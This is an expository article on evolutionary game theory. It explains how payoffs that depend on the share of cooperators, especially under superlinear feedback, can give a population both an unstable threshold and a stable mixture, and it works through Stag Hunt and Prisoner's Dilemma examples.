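# Bistability and intermediate cooperation under superlinear feedback in evolutionary social dilemmas

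## Social dilemmas with fixed payoffs

In a social dilemma, behaviour that benefits an individual can leave the whole group worse off. Musk oxen, for example, form a defensive ring around their young when wolves approach. Hauert (2013) points out in *Mathematical Models of Cooperation* that each ox would be safer in the second row, but the ring would fall apart if every ox stood there. Biologists and social scientists study such situations with evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how strategies spread through a population when their success depends on what others do. The simplest case has two strategies. Cooperators help others at some loss or risk to themselves, and defectors do not. The cooperator share, written ρ, runs from 0 (nobody cooperates) to 1 (everybody does).

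Textbook games have fixed payoffs, but in many real populations payoffs change as cooperation becomes more or less common. Quetti, Civilini and colleagues (2025) model this change in *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation*. They find that if payoffs respond weakly while cooperators are rare and strongly once they are common (superlinear feedback), a population can have two mixed equilibria: an unstable one, which acts as a threshold, and a stable one, in which cooperators and defectors persist together. A two-player game with fixed payoffs cannot have both, as a few lines of algebra show.

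### The payoff matrix and the dilemma strengths

Two players meet, and each either cooperates or defects, so there are four possible payoffs. Each entry below is the payoff to the player named on the left.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| **Defector** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

To see which strategy does better, compare the entries within a column. Against a cooperator, defecting brings a gain of T − R. Against a defector, it brings a gain of P − S. Quetti and colleagues call these two gains the dilemma strengths:

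D_g = T − R

D_r = P − S

A positive value favours defecting and a negative value favours cooperating. The subscripts come from "gamble-intending" and "risk-averting", the terms Ito and Tanimoto (2018) use in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* for the pull to exploit a partner and the pull to avoid exploitation. Peña and Nöldeke (2023) call the same two motives greed and fear in *Cooperative dilemmas with binary actions and multiple players*.

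Two numbers can replace the four payoffs because adding a constant to every entry in a column does not change how the strategies spread, a fact that Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) use throughout their survey, *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*. Shifting the left column until R = 1 and the right column until P = 0 leaves S = −D_r and T = 1 + D_g, the reduced form that Quetti and colleagues use. The shift preserves the direction in which the population moves but changes how much the population earns, so determining whether a group would be better off with more cooperation requires the original payoffs.

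### Four classes of game

These games fall into four classes, depending on the signs of D_g and D_r. In *Evolution and the social contract* (2007), the philosopher Brian Skyrms uses the example of a rowing boat to illustrate three of them.

In the Harmony game, which Skyrms calls Prisoner's Delight, cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does. Skyrms's example is two men in a boat, each with his own pair of oars, with a hot dinner waiting across the lake. Each man will row even if the other slacks, and if the other rows, he would rather row too and get home sooner. Skyrms sets the payoffs at R = 3, S = 1, T = 2 and P = 0, so both dilemma strengths are −1.

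If the men instead sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone sends the boat in circles, so rowing is worthwhile only if the other man rows too. With R = 3, S = 1, T = 2 and P = 2, D_g is −1 and D_r is +1, which makes the game a Stag Hunt.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the men again have their two pairs of oars, but there is no longer a dinner and both are very tired. They could camp where they are. Both would like to be on the far shore, but each prefers to rest whatever the other does. The payoffs are R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2, and both strengths are +1.

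In the Snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift, and each can shovel or stay in the car. A clear road is worth b to each driver, and clearing it costs c, which they split if both shovel. Hence R = b − c/2, S = b − c, T = b and P = 0. When b > c, each driver does better by staying in the car if the other shovels and by shoveling if the other stays. For example, b = 4 and c = 2 give D_g = 1 and D_r = −2. Doebeli and Hauert (2005) point out in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* that if c rises above b but stays below 2b, D_r becomes positive and the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma.

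| Class | D_g | D_r | R, S, T, P in the example | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | positive | positive | 3, 1, 4, 2 | Everybody defects |
| Snowdrift | positive | negative | 3, 2, 4, 0 | A stable mixture |
| Stag Hunt | negative | positive | 3, 1, 2, 2 | All cooperate or all defect, depending on the start |
| Harmony | negative | negative | 3, 1, 2, 0 | Everybody cooperates |

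Whether Harmony counts as a dilemma depends on the definition, and Peña and Nöldeke report little agreement on one. Their own definition requires at least one stable outcome that does not maximise the average payoff, which excludes the hungry rowers. Quetti and colleagues keep Harmony as a fourth class, which is more convenient here because a game with changing payoffs can move into or out of Harmony.

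### How strategies spread

The outcomes in the table follow from a rule for how successful strategies spread, usually the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. It sets each strategy's per-capita growth rate equal to that strategy's payoff minus the population's average payoff. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"* (Tarnita and Traulsen, 2025) describes it as still the most widely used equation in the field.

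Write π_C and π_D for the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, and Δπ = π_C − π_D for the payoff advantage of cooperating. The population average is ρπ_C + (1 − ρ)π_D. Cooperators therefore beat the average by (1 − ρ)Δπ, and multiplying by their share ρ gives

dρ/dt = ρ(1 − ρ)Δπ

Cooperation spreads when cooperators earn more than defectors and shrinks when they earn less. The factor ρ(1 − ρ) affects only the speed of this change. It is largest when the population is evenly split and zero when everyone uses the same strategy, because there are then either no cooperators to reproduce or no defectors to replace.

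Hofbauer and Sigmund derive the same equation from imitation, without genetic inheritance. In their model, a player occasionally looks at another player chosen at random and, if that player earns more, copies their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. This can change the share of cooperators only when one of the two players cooperates and the other defects, which happens in proportion to ρ(1 − ρ). The net flow is again ρ(1 − ρ)Δπ, up to a constant that sets the speed. The equation can therefore describe both bacteria that reproduce and people who copy a neighbour, though for people it assumes a particular way of copying.

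### Why there is at most one mixed equilibrium

If players meet at random, everybody has a probability ρ of meeting a cooperator and 1 − ρ of meeting a defector. The average payoffs are

π_C = ρR + (1 − ρ)S

π_D = ρT + (1 − ρ)P

Subtracting the second line from the first and collecting terms gives

Δπ = ρ(R − T) + (1 − ρ)(S − P) = −(1 − ρ)D_r − ρD_g

Plotted against ρ, this is a straight line. It starts at −D_r, where cooperators are so rare that practically everyone they meet defects, and it ends at −D_g, where practically everyone cooperates. A straight line can cross zero only once (leaving aside the empty case in which both strengths are zero and the strategies always earn the same). A fixed two-player game therefore has at most one interior equilibrium, meaning a share strictly between 0 and 1 at which both strategies earn equally. Setting Δπ to zero puts it at

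ρ* = D_r / (D_r − D_g)

This value lies between 0 and 1 only if D_g and D_r have opposite signs, so the Prisoner's Dilemma and Harmony have no interior equilibrium.

The slope of Δπ at the crossing determines whether the equilibrium is stable. If Δπ is falling, a few extra cooperators push it below zero, so cooperating becomes the worse choice and their share drops back. If Δπ is rising, a few extra cooperators push it above zero, so cooperating becomes the better choice and their share moves further from the equilibrium. More exactly, a small deviation changes at a relative rate of ρ*(1 − ρ*) times the slope. Since ρ*(1 − ρ*) is positive, the equilibrium is stable when the slope is negative and unstable when the slope is positive. This result depends only on Δπ near the crossing, so it holds for curves as well as lines.

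In a game with fixed payoffs, the slope of Δπ is D_r − D_g everywhere. In Snowdrift the slope is negative, so the mixture of cooperators and defectors is stable. With the drivers' payoffs, Δπ = 2 − 3ρ, which is zero at ρ* = 2/3. When the share of cooperators is 0.5, they earn 0.5 more than defectors and their share grows; when it is 0.8, they earn 0.4 less and it shrinks. Game theorists call this stable mixture coexistence. Doebeli and Hauert stress that it is not the best outcome the drivers could reach, since everyone earns about 2.67 at the mixture but would earn 3 if everybody shovelled.

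In the Stag Hunt the slope is positive, so the mixture is unstable and the population ends up at either full defection or full cooperation. Both states are stable because a Stag Hunt has D_r > 0 and D_g < 0. Full defection is stable when D_r > 0 because a rare cooperator then earns less than the defectors around it. Full cooperation is stable when D_g < 0, since a rare defector then earns less than the cooperators.

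### A Stag Hunt with numbers

The game takes its name from a story in Rousseau about hunters who can hold their posts and catch a deer together, or run off after a passing hare. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, supplies payoffs. Hunting hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does. Hunting stag is worth 4 if the partner does the same and 0 if not. Counting stag hunters as cooperators, R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 3, so D_g = −1 and D_r = 3. The payoff advantage of hunting stag is

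Δπ = −3(1 − ρ) + ρ = 4ρ − 3

and the interior equilibrium lies at ρ* = 3/4.

If the share of stag hunters starts at 0.70, a stag hunter earns 0.70 × 4 = 2.8 on average and a hare hunter earns 3. Stag hunting therefore declines, which lowers its payoff further, until nobody hunts stag. If the share starts at 0.80, a stag hunter earns 3.2, and stag hunting spreads until everybody does it. The game is bistable, meaning that it has two stable outcomes for the same payoffs, and the starting share determines which one the population reaches. The set of starting shares that lead to an outcome is called its basin of attraction. The basin of universal hare hunting covers shares below 0.75 and that of universal stag hunting covers shares above 0.75, so the outcome with the lower payoff for everyone has a basin three times as wide.

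Raising the value of a shared deer from 4 to v lowers the threshold to 3/v, which is one half for v = 6 and one quarter for v = 12. The threshold never reaches zero, because a lone stag hunter still gets nothing. A population of hare hunters that follows the replicator equation therefore cannot leave that state by itself, however much the deer is worth, and Skyrms finds the same obstacle in a large class of other adaptive rules.

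Repeating a Prisoner's Dilemma can also turn it into a Stag Hunt, so a game's class can depend on whether payoffs are counted over one round or the whole relationship. Skyrms repeats the tired rowers' Prisoner's Dilemma with a probability of 0.6 after each round that the same pair will play another, which gives 2.5 rounds on average. The two strategies are "always defect" and "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Two tit-for-tat players earn 3 each per round, or 7.5 in total. A tit-for-tat player who meets a constant defector earns 1 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for a total of 4, while the defector earns 7. Two defectors earn 5 each. Over the whole encounter, D_g is −0.5 and D_r is 1, which makes the game a Stag Hunt with a threshold at two thirds. A population that starts evenly split therefore still ends in universal defection.

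### What the straight line depends on

These results assume a large population, random encounters and two strategies. In a small population, chance also changes the share of cooperators and can push it across a threshold. With three strategies, the population's state no longer moves along a line, and the strategy shares can cycle without settling, as in some versions of rock-scissors-paper that Hofbauer and Sigmund analyse.

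The assumption of random encounters matters most in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defectors must earn more than cooperators if both face the same mix of partners. If cooperators met only cooperators and defectors met only defectors, the tired rowers who cooperate would earn 3 and those who defect would earn 2. Skyrms argues that every explanation of cooperation in a true Prisoner's Dilemma works by making encounters less random in this way.

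Tarnita and Traulsen point out a less obvious assumption, that individuals differ in reproductive success only because of the game. In one of their examples, cooperators die out if both types grow equally fast when alone. If cooperators instead grow 1.5 times as fast as defectors when alone, the two types coexist, with cooperators at about 18% (calculated from their equations), although the interaction payoffs still look like a Prisoner's Dilemma. Such differences in growth could mislead researchers who infer a game from the behaviour of microbes or tumour cells.

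Δπ is linear because players interact in pairs and the four payoffs are fixed. It can become nonlinear when players interact in larger groups or when payoffs depend on how many individuals cooperate. A nonlinear Δπ can cross zero more than once, rising at one crossing and falling at the next.

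## How the share of cooperators can set the payoffs

Quetti and colleagues make payoffs depend on cooperation by blending two ordinary two-player games. The base game, G1, is the game people play when nobody cooperates, and the target game, G2, is the one they play when everybody does. At any share in between, each payoff is a weighted average of its values in the two games:

G(ρ) = (1 − f(ρ))G1 + f(ρ)G2

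The feedback map f turns the cooperator share ρ into the weight of the target game. It rises from f(0) = 0 to f(1) = 1. The simplest version is linear feedback, f(ρ) = ρ, in which a population with 30% cooperators plays a game that is 30% target and 70% base.

Averaging the payoffs also averages the dilemma strengths, so D_g and D_r slide from their base values to their target values as f goes from 0 to 1. The formula for the payoff advantage is the same as in a fixed game, except that the strengths now depend on the share:

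Δπ(ρ) = −(1 − ρ)D_r(ρ) − ρD_g(ρ)

The share of cooperators now sets both how often a player meets a cooperator and the payoff from each meeting. Under linear feedback, multiplying the two effects gives a term in ρ², so the straight line of the fixed game generally becomes a parabola.

### Once round the loop

Quetti and colleagues write a game as G(D_g, D_r). In one of their examples the base game is G(−0.9, −0.7), a Harmony game, and the target is G(1, 1), a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating is therefore the better choice when cooperators are very rare and the worse choice when they are very common. With linear feedback,

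D_g(ρ) = −0.9 + 1.9ρ

D_r(ρ) = −0.7 + 1.7ρ

Suppose that 30% of the population cooperates. The strengths are then −0.33 and −0.19, so the game is still Harmony, though weaker than the base game. Cooperators' payoff advantage over defectors is 0.7 × 0.19 + 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.232, and the replicator equation gives their share a growth rate of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.232, or about 0.05 per unit of time. By the time the share reaches 0.35, the strengths have risen to −0.235 and −0.105, and the payoff advantage has dropped to about 0.15, so cooperation is still spreading.

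If 70% cooperate at the start, the strengths are 0.43 and 0.49, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperators earn 0.448 less than defectors. Their share then falls, which makes the payoffs more favourable to them.

In this version of the model, the payoffs respond immediately to the current share of cooperators. If they respond after a delay, the population can overshoot and oscillate.

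### Linear feedback with two targets

The values of Δπ at the two ends of the range determine much of the outcome. Δπ still starts at −D_r and ends at −D_g, but D_r now comes from the base game and D_g from the target. The base game's D_g and the target's D_r affect Δπ only between the ends.

If the target is the Prisoner's Dilemma G(1, 1), Δπ ends at −1. If the base game has a negative D_r, as Harmony and Snowdrift do, Δπ starts above zero. Because Δπ is a parabola, it then crosses zero exactly once, from positive to negative. This crossing is the only stable mixture, and the population reaches it from any mixed starting point.

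If the base game has a positive D_r, Quetti and colleagues find numerically that Δπ stays below zero throughout, and everybody ends up defecting. Rearranging the formula, with D_g and D_r now standing for the base game's values, shows why:

Δπ = −[(1 − ρ)²D_r + ρ(1 − ρ)(1 + D_g) + ρ²]

If a base game has a positive D_r and a D_g of at least −1, no term in the bracket is negative, so the result is full defection. Cooperation can persist when D_g is below −1. For example, G(−4, 0.5) has a threshold at 0.15 and a stable mixture at 0.74.

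With the Harmony game G(−1, −1) as the target, the signs reverse and Δπ ends at +1. If the base game has a positive D_r (a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma), Δπ crosses zero once, from negative to positive. This crossing is an unstable threshold: populations that start below it move to full defection, and those that start above it move to full cooperation. If the base game has a negative D_r and a D_g no higher than 1, any mixed start leads to full cooperation.

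Skyrms's stag hunters, for whom D_g = −1 and D_r = 3, show how much the feedback can matter. Let their game move linearly towards G(−1, −1) as stag hunting spreads. D_g stays at −1, but D_r falls as 3 − 4ρ, meaning that a stag hunter with an unreliable partner loses less and less. The payoff advantage becomes

Δπ = −3 + 8ρ − 4ρ²

which is zero at ρ = 1/2. The feedback lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%, but a population of hare hunters remains stuck.

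A later model by Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, reproduces both patterns with simpler algebra. It also mixes two games in proportion to the current cooperator share, but its base game is the target game with the two strategies' payoffs swapped. This reverses the sign of both dilemma strengths, so when half the population cooperates, the strengths cancel and the two strategies earn the same. Every version of the model therefore has an interior equilibrium at 1/2, which is stable when the target is a Prisoner's Dilemma and an unstable threshold when the target is Harmony.

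Any interior equilibrium of the target game is also an equilibrium of this model. For example, a Snowdrift target with R = 3, S = 1, T = 3.5 and P = 0 gives a threshold at 1/2 and a stable mixture at 2/3, so even linear feedback can produce two interior equilibria if the target is not one of the two corner games. Chen and colleagues chose the swapped base game because it adds no new parameters, and that choice fixes one equilibrium at 1/2.

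### A stable mixture in a Stag Hunt

In the example with base game G(−0.9, −0.7) and target G(1, 1), D_r changes from negative to positive at a cooperator share of about 0.41, and D_g does so at about 0.47. The population therefore plays Harmony below 0.41, a Stag Hunt between 0.41 and 0.47, where D_r is positive but D_g is still negative, and a Prisoner's Dilemma above 0.47.

An interior equilibrium requires strengths of opposite sign (or both zero), so it has to lie in that band. Collecting terms gives

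Δπ = 0.7 − 1.5ρ − 0.2ρ²

which is zero at ρ ≈ 0.441, the value that Quetti and colleagues report. Putting this share back into the strengths gives the equilibrium game, the payoff matrix in force when the population is at rest. It is about G(−0.06, 0.05), a Stag Hunt.

In the model, the share of cooperators returns to the equilibrium of 0.441 from either side, because the payoffs change as soon as the share does. If the payoffs were fixed at their equilibrium values, the game would be a Stag Hunt, and the population would drift away to full defection or full cooperation. Quetti and colleagues use the term "chimera game" for this combination of a stable mixture and equilibrium payoffs that would make it unstable if they were fixed.

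When the target is G(1, 1) and the base game is Harmony, a chimera game arises whenever the base game's D_r exceeds its D_g. D_r then reaches zero first, which puts a Stag Hunt between the Harmony and Prisoner's Dilemma ranges. Swapping the two numbers in the example makes the base game G(−0.7, −0.9) and puts a Snowdrift game there instead. The share of cooperators then settles at about 0.448, almost the same as before, but the equilibrium game now predicts the stability correctly.

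It would be difficult to tell these two populations apart by their payoffs, because at both equilibria the strengths are only about 5% or 6% of the reward for mutual cooperation, which the model sets at 1. Other base games give clearer cases. From G(−1, −0.1), the population settles at a cooperator share of 0.24, where the game is about G(−0.52, 0.16), which is clearly a Stag Hunt.

### Checks with simulated agents

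The replicator equation describes an infinitely large population in which everyone earns exactly the average payoff for their strategy. Quetti and colleagues test whether its predictions survive in a finite population by simulating 2,500 agents. At each step, the program picks two agents at random, a focal player and a model. Each of them plays four randomly chosen members of the population and adds up the payoffs. The focal player then copies the model's strategy with probability

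1 / (1 + exp(−(Π_m − Π_f)))

where Π_m and Π_f are the totals for the model and the focal player. If the model earned 1 more, the focal player copies it with a probability of about 73%. If the totals are equal the probability is 50%, and if the model earned 1 less it is about 27%, so agents often copy a less successful strategy. The program then recalculates the cooperator share and the payoff matrix before the next step.

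Despite this noise, the simulated populations end up close to the predicted shares. When payoff differences are small, the average change in the share is proportional to ρ(1 − ρ)Δπ, as in the replicator equation, so copying errors largely cancel in a big population. The simulations cover targets from all four classes of game but use only the linear map f(ρ) = ρ, so the results for curved maps come from the replicator equation alone.

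These agents also meet at random, as the equation assumes. Results on a grid can be very different. Chen and colleagues simulate 10,000 agents who each play only their four nearest neighbours. With a Prisoner's Dilemma as the target (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 2), the share of cooperators settles near 0.35, where the equation predicts 0.5. With a Harmony target (T = 2, P = 0), populations that start with little more than 10% cooperators reach full cooperation, although the predicted threshold is again 0.5. Chen and colleagues describe the grid results as agreeing with their theory. The Prisoner's Dilemma does still produce a mixture, but a threshold of about 10% instead of 50% is a large error in predicting whether cooperation will take hold. Cooperators in clusters mostly meet one another, so the population-wide share no longer describes the partners each agent faces.

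### Earlier models with changing payoffs

Economists were studying payoffs of this kind two decades earlier. In *Replicator Dynamics with Frequency Dependent Stage Games*, Bruegger (2005) lets every entry of the payoff matrix depend on the strategy shares, and credits the idea to 1994 work by Joosten and others. In related research on players who plan ahead, *Games with frequency-dependent stage payoffs* (Joosten, Brenner and Witt, 2003) analyses infinitely repeated games in which current payoffs depend on how often the players chose each action in the past.

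Bruegger proves that when payoffs change with the shares, the replicator equation still gives exactly one path from each starting point and keeps the shares between 0 and 1, provided the payoff functions are continuous and their slopes are bounded. Adding the same function to every entry in a column still does not change the path, so D_g and D_r are enough to describe the game even when both vary.

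Bruegger shows that with two strategies and payoffs that are linear in the shares, there can be at most one stable and one unstable interior equilibrium. The linear model of Quetti and colleagues is mathematically the same case, because a linear function is determined by its values at ρ = 0 and ρ = 1, which define a base game and a target game. Quetti and colleagues add a systematic comparison between the equilibrium game and the stability of the equilibrium, and they also analyze delays and curved feedback maps.

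One of Bruegger's examples already has a stable mixture that neither of its component games could support. Two firms compete for a prize worth 1. Technology 1 beats technology 2, and firms with the same technology split the prize. If x is the share of firms that use technology 1, that technology costs 0.8x and technology 2 costs 0.2x. Against either type of rival, the better technology brings in an extra 0.5 and costs an extra 0.6x, so its advantage is

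0.5 − 0.6x

Technology 1 is the better choice for every firm when x is below 5/6, and technology 2 is better when x is above 5/6. The market therefore settles at five firms in six using technology 1, whereas one technology would always take over if payoffs were fixed. At this equilibrium the two technologies earn the same against any rival, so the frozen game would not push the population in either direction, and the example is not a chimera game.

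Bruegger comes closer to describing a chimera game when discussing coordination games, the class that includes the Stag Hunt. A table of possible outcomes for this class includes a stable mixture alongside a stable state in which everybody uses the second strategy. This outcome can occur if the game starts as a coordination game and stops being one before everybody has adopted the first strategy. It cannot occur in the games the table is meant for, which remain coordination games at every share, because the state in which everybody uses the first strategy would then also be stable and the only mixture would be unstable.

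### The shape of the feedback map

Quetti and colleagues also consider the maps f(ρ) = ρ^λ, in which payoffs can respond nonlinearly to cooperation and the exponent λ controls the curvature. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their equations, show where the interior equilibrium lies in two examples. The first has the base game G(−0.9, −0.7) and the target G(1, 1), and the second has Skyrms's stag hunters with the target G(−1, −1).

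| λ | Target weight at ρ = 0.3 | Target weight at ρ = 0.7 | Stable mixture, Prisoner's Dilemma target | Threshold, Harmony target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (sublinear) | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 1 (linear) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 2 (superlinear) | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

When λ = 2, the first 30% of cooperators bring about only 9% of the change in payoffs, and the last 30% bring about 51%. When λ = 0.5, the figures are 55% and 16%. The same share of cooperators can therefore produce very different games, depending on λ. In the first example, a population with 30% cooperators plays about G(−0.73, −0.55) if λ = 2, which is well within Harmony, but about G(0.14, 0.23) if λ = 0.5, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

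A larger λ raises the equilibrium share of cooperators in both examples, which helps cooperation in the first and hinders it in the second. When the target is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the game shifts towards rewarding defection only at a higher share of cooperators, so more cooperators persist. Cooperators also need a higher share to benefit from one another when the target is Harmony, so more of them must be present at the start for cooperation to spread. The number of interior equilibria stays the same in both examples, but for some other pairs of games, a superlinear map creates two where linear feedback has none.

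Papers use "synergy" and "saturation" inconsistently for these shapes. Quetti and colleagues describe λ below 1 as synergistic and λ above 1 as a slower response that reflects saturation, yet the first version of their paper also attributes the results at λ = 2 to synergy. *Synergy and Discounting of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Hauert, Michor and colleagues, 2006) uses synergy to mean that each additional cooperator in a group adds more to the shared benefit than the one before, which is a convex relationship like λ = 2. Its example of the opposite, discounting, is yeast cells that gain less and less from extra food as they become saturated.

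"Slower" is also misleading, because the payoffs adjust instantly for every value of λ. "Superlinear" is more precise and means that the map is convex and lies below the line f(ρ) = ρ.

### Where payoffs might respond to cooperation

Corruption is one of Bruegger's main examples. Officials who take bribes have less need to hide it and are less likely to be punished when many of their colleagues do the same, so corruption becomes more profitable as it spreads. Social norms can work similarly, because breaking a norm feels worse when more people follow it.

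Quetti and colleagues suggest liquid markets, online reputation systems and social norms as possible applications. They connect curved feedback maps with behaviour such as saving energy or choosing low-carbon products, which may achieve little while few people do it but become more attractive once social approval and imitation reinforce it. A response that starts weak and grows stronger later suggests a convex map. But if the incentive to cooperate keeps growing as more people join in, the target game is something like Harmony. For a base game in which lone cooperators do worse than defectors, the linear model then predicts a tipping point, with no lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors. A researcher would need to estimate both games and the shape of the map to predict the outcome in a real case. Quetti and colleagues did not fit their model to data from any of these settings, and all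 the results in their figures come from equations and simulations.

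## How superlinear feedback creates a threshold and a stable mixture

A population has both a threshold and a stable mixture only if the payoff advantage of cooperating changes sign twice as cooperators become more common. Whether it does depends on the base game, the target game and how quickly the population moves from one to the other. Splitting the payoff advantage into a part from each game makes these influences easier to see.

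### The payoff advantage as a weighted average

Let Δπ1 be the payoff advantage of cooperating in the base game and Δπ2 the advantage in the target game. Both games have fixed payoffs, so each advantage is a straight line:

Δπ1 = −(1 − ρ)D_r1 − ρD_g1

Δπ2 = −(1 − ρ)D_r2 − ρD_g2

The digit at the end of each strength shows which game it belongs to. The strengths in the game that the population actually plays are averages of these, with weights 1 − f and f, so the payoff advantage is the same average:

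Δπ = (1 − f)Δπ1 + fΔπ2

The payoff difference between cooperators and defectors is an average of the differences in the two games. The two strategies can therefore earn the same only at a share of cooperators where cooperators earn more in one game and defectors earn more in the other, or where they earn the same in both. If both games are Prisoner's Dilemmas, defectors earn more in both at every share, so no feedback map, however curved, can sustain cooperation. If both are Harmony games, any population that starts with both strategies ends in full cooperation.

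A Stag Hunt base with a Prisoner's Dilemma target allows more outcomes. Δπ2 is negative at every share, but Δπ1 is negative below the Stag Hunt's own threshold and positive above it. Suppose f stays small until cooperators are well past that threshold. While cooperators are rare, they earn less than defectors because they seldom meet one another. Once they pass the threshold, they earn more in the Stag Hunt, and the target game has too little weight to cancel this advantage. When cooperation is common, the target game has most of the weight and defectors earn more again.

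Δπ is thus negative, then positive, then negative again as cooperators become more common. The first sign change is an unstable threshold, and the second is a stable mixture. A neighbourhood watch might work like this. A lone volunteer achieves little and pairs on patrol deter burglars, but once burglary has almost stopped, each volunteer would do better to stay at home.

### A worked example

Take the Stag Hunt G(−0.9, 0.1) as the base game, the Prisoner's Dilemma G(1, 1) as the target and f(ρ) = ρ² as the feedback map. The two advantages are

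Δπ1 = ρ − 0.1

Δπ2 = −1

and their weighted average is

Δπ = (1 − ρ²)(ρ − 0.1) − ρ² = −0.1 + ρ − 0.9ρ² − ρ³

This rises through zero at ρ ≈ 0.113 and falls through zero at ρ ≈ 0.562. The coefficients of ρ² and ρ³ are both negative, so the curve bends downwards everywhere and cannot cross zero a third time. The table shows each game's contribution, with the result for linear feedback in the last column.

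| Cooperator share | Target weight, ρ² | Contribution of base game | Contribution of target game | Δπ with f = ρ² | Δπ with f = ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | −0.050 | −0.003 | −0.052 | −0.098 |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.096 | −0.040 | 0.056 | −0.120 |
| 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.219 | −0.123 | 0.097 | −0.188 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.300 | −0.250 | 0.050 | −0.300 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.306 | −0.490 | −0.184 | −0.520 |
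| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.152 | −0.810 | −0.658 | −0.820 |

If 5% of the population cooperates at the start, the game is almost the same as the base game. The share of cooperators is below the Stag Hunt's threshold, so they earn 0.052 less than defectors. Their share falls to 1% after about 22 time units in the replicator equation and continues towards zero.

If 20% of the population cooperates at the start, the target game has a weight of only 4%, and cooperators earn 0.056 more than defectors. The share of cooperators therefore rises. Their advantage also grows at first, peaking at about 0.097 when 35% cooperate. Half the population cooperates after about 17 units of time, and growth then slows as the share approaches 56.2%.

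If 90% cooperate at the start, the game is approximately G(0.64, 0.83), a Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperators earn 0.658 less than defectors. The cooperators' share drops to 0.6 within about 8 units of time and settles at the same mixture. A population can therefore reach 0.562 from above or below, but not if it starts below 0.113. At the mixture, the game is approximately G(−0.30, 0.38), a Stag Hunt, which would make the mixture unstable if the payoffs stopped changing.

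Small deviations from the mixture halve about every 3 units of time, while small deviations from the threshold take about 9 units to double. A population that starts close to the threshold therefore stays near it for a long time, and a brief observer could mistake the threshold for a stable state.

The base game, a Stag Hunt, already has a threshold at 10% cooperators, and feedback raises it only to 11.3%. Feedback has a larger effect on where populations above the threshold end up. They would all reach full cooperation if the game stayed fixed, but with feedback they stop at 56%. Full cooperation is no longer stable because a lone defector among cooperators is playing the target game, where defecting against a cooperator earns a higher payoff than cooperating.

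With linear feedback, both equilibria vanish. The payoff advantage becomes

Δπ = −0.1 + 0.1ρ − ρ²

Under the linear map, cooperators' payoff minus defectors' payoff peaks at −0.0975, at a share of 0.05, so defectors always earn more and every mixed start leads to full defection. At a share of 0.35, for example, the linear map gives the Prisoner's Dilemma a weight of 0.35, compared with 0.12 under the superlinear map, and this more than cancels what cooperators gain from the Stag Hunt.

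### How strongly the map must curve

Quetti and colleagues find such pairs for some Stag Hunt base games when the target is G(1, 1), but note that λ = 2 gives much the same picture as λ = 1 for most base games. Whether a particular map is curved enough follows from the average derived above. With G(1, 1) as the target, Δπ2 is −1 at every share, and Δπ is positive when

f < Δπ1 / (1 + Δπ1)

The right-hand side is the break-even weight of the target game, at which cooperators and defectors earn the same. In the worked example it equals (ρ − 0.1)/(ρ + 0.9). It is zero when the share of cooperators is 0.1, rises to 0.2 at a share of 0.35 and reaches 0.47 when everybody cooperates. Cooperation spreads where the feedback map lies below this curve and declines where it lies above.

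For a power map, the condition is ρ^λ < Δπ1/(1 + Δπ1). Taking logarithms and dividing by ln ρ, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

λ > ln[Δπ1 / (1 + Δπ1)] / ln ρ

Because Δπ is negative at both ends, two interior equilibria exist if cooperators earn more than defectors at any share in between. The critical exponent is therefore the minimum of the right-hand side over shares above 0.1, which is about 1.47 and occurs at a share of about 0.25. A map with λ = 1.4 is superlinear, but full defection is still the only stable state.

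| λ | Unstable threshold | Stable mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 1.4 | none | none |
| 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

The two equilibria appear together near a cooperator share of 0.25 and move apart as λ grows. The point where such a pair appears or vanishes is called a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. With increasing λ, the threshold approaches the base game's threshold of 0.1 and the mixture approaches full cooperation, because the target game has almost no weight until nearly everybody cooperates. For the same reason, any Stag Hunt base game gives such a pair if λ is large enough.

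However, the exponent may have to be much larger than 2. For the base game G(−0.5, 0.5), the critical exponent is about 4.7. Cooperators in this game start to benefit from one another only at the game's own threshold, when half the population cooperates. With an exponent of 2, the Prisoner's Dilemma already has a weight of ρ² = 0.25 by then.

Quetti and colleagues keep all dilemma strengths between −1 and 1. Solving the condition for every Stag Hunt base game in that range gives two interior equilibria for about 11% of them when λ = 2 and the target is G(1, 1), and for none with a D_r above about 0.36. The 11% is a share of the area on a plot of D_g against D_r, so it doesn't measure how often such games occur in real populations.

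Other kinds of base game can also fail to produce both a threshold and a stable mixture. Quetti and colleagues illustrate the effect of λ with the Harmony game G(−0.2, −0.8) as the base and G(1, 1) as the target. The break-even weight then falls from 0.44 to 0.17 as cooperation spreads, so any increasing feedback map crosses it exactly once. The only interior equilibrium is a stable mixture, at a cooperator share of 0.17 when λ = 0.5, 0.37 when λ = 1 and 0.56 when λ = 2. Changing the curvature moves this mixture but cannot add a threshold below it.

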